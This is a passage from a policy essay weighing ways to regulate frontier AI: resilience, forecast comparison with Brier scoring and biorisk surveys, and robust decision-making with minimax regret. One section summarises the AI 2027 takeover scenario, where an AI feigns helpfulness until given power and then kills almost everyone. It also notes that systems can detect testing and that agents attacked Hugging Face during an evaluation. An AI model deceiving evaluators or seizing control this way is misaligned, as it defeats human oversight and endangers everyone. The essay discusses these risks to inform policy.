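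These data support about half of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. AI has helped defenders find flaws, and no wave of attacks on the same scale has followed. But defenders can't fix flaws nearly as fast as they find them, because there are too few people to do the work. Funding maintainers would probably improve security more than a better model for finding flaws would.

### Harms that leave no one to recover

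Resilience assumes that most of society survives the first blow and has time to respond. That assumption fails in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. An AI with aims of its own behaves helpfully until people have handed it much of the economy and the armed forces, then kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens. Backups are useless in that world, and the defences run on the same AI that attacks.

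The journalist Derek Thompson raises a milder form of the objection. He accepts that AI is changing the job market slowly but thinks its dangers are different. An attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new model, and even developers don't know in advance what each model will be able to do. Thompson thinks this can justify keeping some products off the market.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could upset the balance between attack and defence for a while, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. But they doubt that restrictions would give defenders much more time, since they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. If a government relied on restrictions and a breakthrough then made powerful models cheap to train, the damage would be greater because nobody had prepared.

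They respond to *AI 2027* by arguing that organisations don't hand important decisions to a system until it has proved reliable in less important ones, so a dangerous system would usually fail early and lose its access. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and think AI can help detect it. They also expect defences against human attackers to work against a hostile AI, which would still need materials and equipment to make a pathogen. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, but further measurements ruled this out.

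This reply works better against Thompson than against *AI 2027*. Early trials don't protect anyone from a system that can tell it is being tested, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan have since admitted neglecting this kind of risk. The asteroid is also an odd example for their side, because astronomers pointed their best telescopes at it even though the risk might have been zero. Kapoor and Narayanan do want more research on AI risks, but AI researchers have no measurement that could settle the matter in a few weeks.

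### Does resilience favour one worldview?

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four kinds, and they think the first three help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, for example by hiring technical experts into government
- preparing for harm directly, with early warning systems, incident reports and defences against known risks
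- spreading AI more widely, through open models, more competition and several regulators instead of one

They admit that the fourth kind could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still pursue it "cautiously" and be ready to change course. But nobody can take back an open model once it is released, so this approach depends on their worldview being right.

The other three are close to neutral, and people who take superintelligence seriously want some of them too. In a RAND exercise, participants had to respond to a crisis called the "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants stressed the need to build resilience beforehand, including tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends both resilience and mutual restraint between the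 United States and China.

Mazarr's combination shows that the case for resilience is not always neutral between worldviews. Someone who expects AI to be a normal technology and someone who fears it will cause extinction can both support better hospital backups. But a government can conclude that resilience makes restrictions unnecessary only if it believes the worst harms are survivable, and the two sides disagree about that.

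Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience, unlike limits on releases, imposes no costs on AI companies. The burden then falls on taxpayers, hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, and a supporter of precaution could reasonably ask why the companies that create the risk shouldn't contribute. A levy on frontier developers to pay for repairs would address that objection without restricting any model.

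Politics is another obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has not been good at, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. A resilience plan gives no protection if it isn't funded, so a fair comparison has to use the version that a legislature is likely to fund.

### Approval that gives defenders time

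Kapoor and Narayanan think an intervention needs a stronger justification if it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would do the first two but not the third, because Congress would have to pass it. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models appear to have done all three.

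They also fear that such powers grow. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later had to relax the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. An agency that approves each frontier model might soon ask for control over open models too, since its approvals would mean little if people could download a similar model elsewhere.

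Supporters of resilience are more favourable to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders a head start. Its value depends on how much defenders can fix in that time. At the pace of repairs in 2026, holding back a model for three months would give maintainers time to fix about 290 of the 4,458 flaws in Anthropic's backlog. With five times the capacity, they could fix nearly 1,500. Supporters would therefore want any approval law to give defenders access to the model during the review, pay for the repairs, and set a fixed time limit so that officials couldn't extend the review into a ban.

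## The case for comparing forecast outcomes

A legislator who sets a time limit for reviewing a frontier model has to decide how many weeks of delay to accept for a smaller chance of an attack. Any answer implies probabilities, even if nobody writes them down. Advocates of forecasting want to collect skilled forecasters' estimates of these probabilities if a bill passes and if it fails, publish them before the vote, and check them against events afterwards.

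### The probability behind a vote

Cost–benefit analysis estimates a rule's expected value in money. It prices each possible effect, weights that price by the effect's probability and subtracts the costs from the benefits. Economists price a death by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $80 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death.

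Suppose, with invented numbers, that an approval requirement costs $0.5 billion a year in testing and staff, and another $3 billion in benefits that arrive late. It halves the yearly probability, p, of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage:

net benefit = 0.5 × p × $1,000 billion − $3.5 billion

An official who puts the yearly risk at 1% expects a gain of $1.5 billion a year from the rule, and one who puts it at 0.01% expects a loss of $3.45 billion. The rule breaks even at a yearly risk of 0.7%, so anyone who accepts the other numbers and votes for it is acting as if the risk is higher than that. The two officials only have to settle whether the risk is above or below 0.7%.

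*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk that a lone attacker or a very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Its model combines six quantities, from the number of people with relevant training to the deaths such an epidemic would cause. If AI gave many more science graduates the necessary laboratory skills and also helped attackers plan, Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, equivalent to a loss of about $100 billion. A rule that prevented a tenth of this loss would be worth about $10 billion a year.

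However, Righetti's 90% range for deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. At the same price per death, a rule that removed the whole danger for $50 billion a year would cost far more than the $10 billion in deaths it prevented at the bottom of the range, and far less than the $2.5 trillion at the top. An expected-value calculation would average over the range, and that average depends mostly on the high end, which has the least evidence behind it.

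### Keeping score

Once forecasters state a probability, others can score it. A common method is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (Hickman, 2024) gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus, a forecasting website where Hickman worked, asked its users whether Russia would invade before 2023. They put the probability at 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. Those forecasts score 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09.

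On 28 January 2022, President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility". Nobody can score that forecast, because it would have been consistent with Russia invading or not invading. Even when a forecast can be scored, a single score doesn't show much about the forecaster, who may have been lucky, so a long record of scores is more informative.

### Biological risk from language models

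Forecasters have applied this approach to biological risk from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. An approval requirement is supposed to reduce this risk, among others. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the experts, 27 knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity, and 78% had a doctorate. The generalists were superforecasters, people who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

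Everyone first estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again on the assumption that tests in early 2026 had shown AI to have one of thirteen capabilities, and again with safeguards in place. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

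| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI capabilities.

The safeguards would require developers to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. They would also require companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The median expert thought the package would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. With 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the lowest number that counts, the fall in annual risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would save 850 lives a year in expectation, worth about $7 billion at Righetti's price per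 life. The 0.4% estimate covers both measures together, so Congress can't use it to tell how much of the benefit would come from rules on AI developers and how much from DNA screening.

The condition in the second row came true almost at once. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team of virologists on the test. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers meant that the risk for 2028 had risen fivefold.

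A later survey suggests that experts did not revise their estimates as these conditional forecasts implied. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about much the same risk after o3 had passed the test, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the respondents were partly different kinds of people and the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. But it is a reason not to assume that forecasters will believe what their conditional forecasts implied once the condition is met.

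The same survey included a more practical test. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks of the kind that someone needs to reconstruct a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks. In the group with language models, 5.2% did, and chance could explain the difference. Before they saw the results, forecasters had expected much more help from AI:

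| Success rate | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters' median | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together. They said that if a future trial found that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would put the risk at 0.7%.

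Forecasters expected AI to take longer to pass a difficult virology test than it did, then overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. A regulator who had planned to act when a model passed that test would have chosen the wrong trigger, at least for the models of mid-2025. A trial like Active Site's would be a better trigger if somebody repeats it often enough to keep up with new models.

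### Forecasting what a policy does

The biosecurity survey asked about risk with certain safeguards in place. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, reports a survey that asked directly how much difference policies would make. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

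Participants first forecast the US economy overall, and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave it a 14% probability on average. Their median forecast for annual economic growth in the late 2040s was 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% at the start of 2025 to 58.3% by 2050, or 55% in the rapid scenario. They disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so research on its economic effects is probably more useful for economic policy than research on its timing.

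Participants then estimated how six policies, none of them a rule on releasing AI models, would affect growth and participation in work by 2030. Economists expected a large federal programme to speed up AI to have the biggest effect on growth, and a guaranteed job for any adult who wanted one to have the biggest positive effect on participation. Only 13.7% of economists supported the job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the public. The policy most economists supported was retraining for displaced workers, at 71.8%, although they expected it to add only 0.1 percentage points to growth and 0.5 to participation. Forecasts of a couple of outcomes don't settle which policy people want, because people also care about costs and about outcomes they weren't asked to forecast.

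Karger and colleagues told participants to estimate each policy's effect on its own, ignoring the conditions that might lead to its adoption. They did so because many participants thought rapid AI progress would make policies such as a universal basic income more likely. If asked only how fast the economy would grow if Congress adopted a basic income, participants might have assumed rapid AI progress and forecast high growth. The basic income would then have seemed to cause growth that really came from AI.

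### How a good policy can look harmful

The mistake can reverse the apparent effect of a policy. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated policy or event occurs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that we live in a dangerous world and a 70% chance that we live in a safe one. Without a policy, the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10% in dangerous worlds and 1% in safe ones, and the policy halves the risk in both. Governments are more likely to act when they see signs of danger, so they adopt the policy in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones.

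| | Policy adopted | Policy not adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous worlds | 24% of all worlds, with a 5% risk | 6% of all worlds, with a 10% risk |
| Safe worlds | 14% of all worlds, with a 0.5% risk | 56% of all worlds, with a 1% risk |

The average risk in each column is:

- policy adopted: (0.24 × 5% + 0.14 × 0.5%) / 0.38 = 3.3%
- policy not adopted: (0.06 × 10% + 0.56 × 1%) / 0.62 = 1.9%

Catastrophe is more likely in worlds that adopt the policy than in worlds that don't, even though the policy reduces the risk in every world that adopts it. This is because dangerous worlds make up 63% of those that adopt it and only 10% of those that don't. The average risk would be 1.85% if every world adopted the policy and 3.7% if none did. The difference between these two averages is the policy's causal effect, which is what a legislator needs to know.

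Better forecasters would not solve this problem, because even a perfect forecaster should put the chance of a catastrophe at 3.3% if the policy passes and 1.9% if it fails. The problem could well arise with the MONITOR Act, since an alarming incident would make Congress more likely to pass the bill and would also be evidence that AI is dangerous.

### Asking a better question

One remedy is to ask about the policy separately for dangerous and safe worlds. In the example, forecasters would then compare 5% with 10% in the dangerous worlds and 0.5% with 1% in the safe ones, and see that the policy halves the risk in both. Weighting those answers by 30% and 70% gives the correct totals of 1.85% with the policy and 3.7% without it. For a real bill, the question could specify what the best AI models can do at the time of the vote and how many serious incidents have occurred. This works only if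 the description captures most of what affects both the vote and the risk. If senators also have secret briefings, some of the bias will remain.

Another approach is to hold the reason for adoption constant. Forecasters could say what they expect if the bill passes by one vote and what they expect if it fails by one vote. A single vote may depend on a senator's illness or a local election, and these have little to do with how dangerous AI is, so the two worlds should be similar apart from the law. But a forecast can be scored only if the vote is that close.

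Karger and colleagues' instruction to ignore the conditions for adoption is simpler and works for any policy. But nobody can check whether participants followed it. Nor can anyone score their answers, because nobody observes the counterfactual. If Congress passes a bill, for example, forecasters never learn whether they were right about what would have happened if it had failed.

An agency could solve both problems by randomising smaller decisions, though Congress is unlikely to decide on a national licence this way. Suppose the agency had to choose between a four-week and an eight-week review for a group of similar models. Forecasters could predict the incidents under each, and the agency could then assign the reviews at random. A model's danger would not affect which review it got, and the agency could score both sets of forecasts.

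### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject this approach for existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They argue that neither past records nor a tested theory can supply the odds of an AI catastrophe, which is also the premise of their case for resilience. By contrast, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroid impacts happen because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would give a very low risk of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to the AI we have now.

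Narayanan and Kapoor call estimates without such a basis "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters spent months in 2022 estimating long-term dangers and trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

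They also argue that track records can't show whom to believe, because scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that showing the first is better would take about a trillion forecasts with Brier scores, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, another common scoring rule.

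Those numbers are so high because the two forecasters predict different events, most of which are fairly likely. If both instead predicted the same events, all with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, the better forecaster would gain about 0.0025 per event under the logarithmic score, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Reaching 95% confidence would then require roughly (1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)², or about 1,100, events. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable in principle, but the main obstacle is that nobody has 1,100 events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

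Their political argument, which doesn't depend on any of this, is that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that stops a company from publishing a model owes the company an explanation based on more than a forecaster's hunch. They would allow forecasts of more ordinary things, such as progress on well-designed AI tests or changes in the labour market.

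### Replies to the objection

Hickman replies that Narayanan and Kapoor also make forecasts, but without numbers. They describe policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk, though Hickman asks by how much. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* raises a related question about philosophers who dismiss AI risk: do they think the risk is negligible, or do they think we should ignore it even though it isn't? Giving a probability would at least make clear which they mean.

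Using numbers also makes mistakes easier to find, including one in Hickman's own essay. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk already implies a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. If the person had said "extremely unlikely", "unlikely" and "more worried", nobody could have found the inconsistency.

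This is a good reply to the claim that probabilities add nothing, but it doesn't answer the political argument, because the probabilities are still guesses even if they are consistent. A better reply to the political argument is that doing nothing also needs a justification. A government that lets a company release a dangerous model exposes everyone else to a risk, based on the controversial belief that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, while supporters of precaution put it on those who create the danger. No forecast can settle which of them is right.

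A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem, which affects even an accurate forecast of extinction. Such a forecast already includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. Someone may say 1% because they expect strict regulation, and a legislator who decides not to regulate because the number is low would make the forecast wrong. Similarly, the chance that an asteroid will destroy us may be low partly because we would try to deflect it. A single probability of doom is therefore of little use to a legislator, who needs separate estimates of the risk with and without the policy.

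### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, which gives some evidence about both sides' claims. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
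|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of school competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about green technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

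Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, perhaps enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula. A government that pays for forecasts should therefore also ask for a trend line, and expect the forecasters to explain why their forecasts differ from it.

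Most importantly for this dispute, accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. The best and worst forecasters were about equally worried about extinction. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that track records would not show whom to trust about extinction. It also counts, though not decisively, against Hickman's hope that short-term forecasts about AI would reveal whose view of the technology is right. The questions covered many subjects besides AI, and the four AI results above probably rose together, so they provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

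Other results support Narayanan and Kapoor less. They advised users of such forecasts to prefer superforecasters to AI experts, but the superforecasters did worse on these AI questions. They also doubted that combining forecasts would help, but it did on short-term questions. They recommended forecasts of AI milestones as more reliable than forecasts of extinction, but participants made their clearest errors on milestones. Newer projects such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts monthly, may better show who forecasts AI well. The tournament's next large group of questions can't be scored until 2030, well after Congress has to decide about approval.

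On balance, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no legislature should restrict AI on the grounds that a panel's median estimate of extinction risk is 3% rather than 0.38%. Their argument is much weaker against forecasts of nearer-term steps, such as whether novices can complete a laboratory task with a model's help. Those forecasts are often wrong too, but a trial can show this within months, and forecasters can then revise their estimates of the larger risk. Most of the forecasters who had overestimated AI's help had the chance to do this after Active Site's trial.

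### A forecast for the MONITOR Act

Advocates of forecasting would compare the MONITOR Act's approval requirement with the best alternative as well as with doing nothing. Williams and colleagues' survey allows a rough comparison for biological risk. If approval is how the government gets developers to adopt safeguards, it deserves credit for part of the fall in annual epidemic risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, which was worth about $7 billion a year. If Congress required the same safeguards and DNA screening directly, approval could act only on the remaining 0.1 percentage points of added risk from AI. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, removing that risk would save 100 lives a year, worth about $0.8 billion. Deadlier epidemics would raise both dollar figures, but approval would still add only about a ninth as much as the safeguards.

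A requirement that cost several billion dollars a year would then have to be justified mainly by how much it reduced other dangers, such as loss of control over AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most convincing for these dangers, because forecasters have much less evidence about them.

Before the vote, Congress could commission forecasts of results that will be known within two years of the law taking effect, such as how many weeks a typical review takes, how many models officials refuse, whether developers release their models abroad first, and how often agents break into other people's systems per million runs. Forecasters should estimate these results both for the bill passing and for it failing, at several stated levels of AI capability. If the law expired after two years unless Congress renewed it, legislators deciding whether to renew it could give more weight to the forecasters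 whose predictions had come true.

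## The case for policies that hold up across many futures

Suppose one official puts the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. Forecasters' track records can't show which of them is right. Analysts who start from deep uncertainty would look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably across many plausible futures, rather than try to make the two agree on the risk. They would do so because both officials might support such a policy, though for different reasons.

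Robert Lempert, of the research organisation RAND, helped to develop the best-known method for finding policies that hold up across many futures. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), he argues that when the world is changing quickly, predictions can "undermine trust and hinder good decisions". *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes two ways this can happen. People who distrust a prediction argue about it instead of discussing solutions, and nothing gets decided. People who trust it choose a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

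### Testing a plan against 200 futures

The method, called Robust Decision Making, starts with a plan and searches for futures in which the plan would fail. In 2007 RAND used it to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. In 2005 the agency had adopted a long-range plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and recycled water by 600%, but it had not considered climate change.

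Managers and local people first met the analysts to discuss their goals, their options and what they did not know. The agency counted the plan as a failure in any future where its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

The analysts then ran the plan through a computer model 200 times. Each run used a different combination of assumptions about things like the climate, the price of imported water and how well the agency carried out its plan. The plan failed in about 120 of the runs.

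Next they looked for what those 120 futures had in common. The plan failed when three things happened together: precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If any of the three was missing, the plan generally did reasonably well.

Finally, the agency revised the plan so that every five years it would compare projected supply with demand and take corrective action if the gap passed a set limit. This rule cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30 with no change in near-term investments. The agency also decided to recycle more water and to store more from wet years, which brought the number down to 25. Customers could agree to the five-year check without accepting a climate forecast, and Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped to win support even from those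 who doubted climate change.

The method can also identify the assumption that a decision depends on. In 2007 Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, and both the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND ran a model with thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. Both agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. In the model, the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it.

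An analyst of the MONITOR Act could easily make the same mistake by leaving out the informal federal licensing that may already exist.

### Regret and approval before release

Robust Decision Making often compares policies by their regret, the gap between a policy's result in one future and the best result available in that future. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a policy's maximum regret as its largest regret in any future. The minimax-regret rule chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

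Suppose a legislature has three options and considers three futures: AI advances fast and is dangerous, advances fast and is safe, or advances slowly. The scores are invented and out of 100, with regrets in brackets.

| | Fast and dangerous | Fast and safe | Slow | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | 60 (0) | 40 (50) | 50 (25) | 50 |
| Reporting rules | 40 (20) | 70 (20) | 70 (5) | 20 |
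| No new rules | 0 (60) | 90 (0) | 75 (0) | 60 |

Reporting is not the best policy in any of these futures, but it wins because it is never far behind the best.

Someone who multiplies scores by probabilities may choose differently. If one official gives the three futures probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, the expected scores are 54 for approval, 52 for reporting and 33 for no new rules, so that official would choose approval. If a second official gives them probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45%, the scores are 46.5, 67 and 74.25, so that official would choose no new rules. Reporting is second best for both. Accepting it would lower the first official's expected score by 2 points and the second's by about 7, whereas accepting the other's favourite would lower them by 21 and about 28.

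An analyst can also work out what someone would have to believe to prefer each policy. If the two safer futures are equally likely, reporting has the highest expected score when the probability of the dangerous future is between 24% and 56%. The officials then only have to decide whether the probability is below, within or above that range.

These results depend on the scores. Suppose reporting scores only 5 in the dangerous future, perhaps because companies file their reports and nobody acts on them. Its maximum regret would rise to 55, and approval would have the lowest, at 50. No set of probabilities would then give reporting the highest expected score.

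So under this method the officials don't have to agree on how likely danger is, but they still have to agree on what each policy would do if danger came. That is a serious limitation for AI, because people who disagree about the risk often disagree about the remedies too. Analysts could treat the scores of 40 and 5 as two separate futures and test the policies in both, but minimax regret would then lead them to approval, the same choice they would reach by using only the more pessimistic view of reporting.

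### What rival proposals take for granted

Another way to find a policy that people with different views can support is to compare the assumptions behind their proposals. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Mina Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), does this for five US proposals from 2023 and 2024. (Mina Narayanan is a different researcher from Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*.) The proposals were OpenAI's account of its own safety practices, a plan from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, California's SB 1047 and a framework from four US senators.

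For each proposal, the CSET researchers listed conditions that would have to be true for it to work. These are some of them:

| Assumption | Proposals that make it |
|---|---|
| Frameworks or standards for managing risk are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and government need to share information | 5 |
| Companies' disclosures about AI development are useful | 5 |
| Outside auditors exist and can audit AI systems | 4 |
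| Government has the talent for technical work such as setting standards | 4 |
| Systems for reporting incidents are necessary | 3 |
| Licences for frontier AI are useful | 2 |

The proposals showed little agreement about which techniques reduce harm. Only two or three relied on preventing the theft of models, and equally few on labelling AI-generated content, tracing harms back to a model or monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power. Only the scholars and the senators wanted licences, the measure closest to approval before release.

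Narayanan and colleagues conclude that a government can act now on the shared assumptions, for example by funding ways to share information, without first choosing among the proposals. This is good advice, and it favours the reporting rules in the table. But all five proposals could share a mistake. Four assume that capable auditors exist, although research cited in the CSET paper found that auditors often lack independence and clear standards. The sample also leaves out people who, like Martin Casado, would prefer few new rules. And we can't decide whether reporting deserves 40 or 5 just from a belief that disclosure is useful, because that doesn't establish how useful it is.

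### Three strategies in different futures

CSET compared assumptions but did not test the proposals in different futures. A 2024 analysis of global strategies came closer to doing that. It varied how soon AI could replace a person at any remote job, and how hard alignment is, meaning the prevention of misalignment. It then compared three strategies:

- cooperative development, in which national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead and build AI that protects against dangerous systems
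- strategic advantage, in which the United States or a group of allies takes control of AI development and races to a dominant position
- a global moratorium, in which an international agreement slows or stops frontier development

Roughly, these were the preferred strategies:

| Time until such AI | Alignment is easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
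| 5 to 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation with much stricter oversight | Moratorium |
| Over 20 years | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

The analysts thought a moratorium might be necessary if the AI was only two or three years away, even if alignment was easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

They treated cooperation as the default, partly because a government can switch strategies later. Countries that already cooperate can tighten their rules into a moratorium, or one of them can begin to race. Moving from a race to cooperation is much harder because the race has destroyed trust. Ending a moratorium is also risky, because if chips kept improving while research stopped, AI could advance very suddenly when research resumed.

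This map is useful, but it is based on judgment rather than calculation, and it assumes that all three strategies are feasible. It also shows which strategy is preferred in each future but not by how much, so it can't be used to calculate regret. A government should want to know, for example, if racing is only slightly better than cooperation in the futures that favor it but leads to war in the others. Switching strategies later also requires knowing which future has arrived, and there is the least time to find out when timelines are short, which is when a switch is most needed.

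### Is "good enough" a sound rule?

Supporters of Robust Decision Making often recommend robust satisficing, which means choosing the policy that does well enough over the widest range of futures. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this rule is reasonable. They trace its main appeal to the worry that a policy may look best under someone's best guess but be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. They also point out that the methods are too new, and the policies too long-term, for anyone to know whether the rule leads to better decisions, so its defenders have to rely on argument.

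One objection is that the rule implicitly assigns probabilities, because counting a plan's failures in 200 futures treats them all as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad offer a reply for analysts who count sets of probabilities instead of futures. If the evidence is too weak to support any single set, then no set is the correct one, and counting them doesn't imply how likely each is to be correct. They think the objection is harder to answer when analysts count futures, because exactly one future will happen. Minimax regret avoids the objection because it involves no counting, but a single extreme future can then decide the result.

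They defend the "good enough" part by comparing futures, or sets of probabilities, to voters. If each of the three futures in the table votes only for its best policy, "no new rules" wins by two votes to one despite scoring 0 in the dangerous future. The result also depends on how the options are divided. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% want the tax alone. If the combined policy is split into two versions, with large and small subsidies, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Letting voters support every policy they find acceptable largely solves this problem, and robust satisficing does roughly that.

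Choosing a policy that is acceptable across many futures solves the problem only if "acceptable" means the same thing whichever other policies are being considered. Robust Decision Making usually defines it by regret, which can change when someone adds an option. Suppose a member of Congress proposes a ban on new frontier models that scores 95, 10 and 20 in the three futures. Its maximum regret is 80, too high for it to win under minimax regret. But it raises the best available score in the dangerous future from 60 to 95. The maximum regret of reporting therefore rises from 20 to 55, while that of approval stays at 50, so approval now wins even though neither policy has changed.

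For this reason, Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold, especially where catastrophe is possible. They note that if climate change made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even after learning that nothing could have prevented it. Every policy would have zero regret in that future, so regret alone would not measure how bad that future was.

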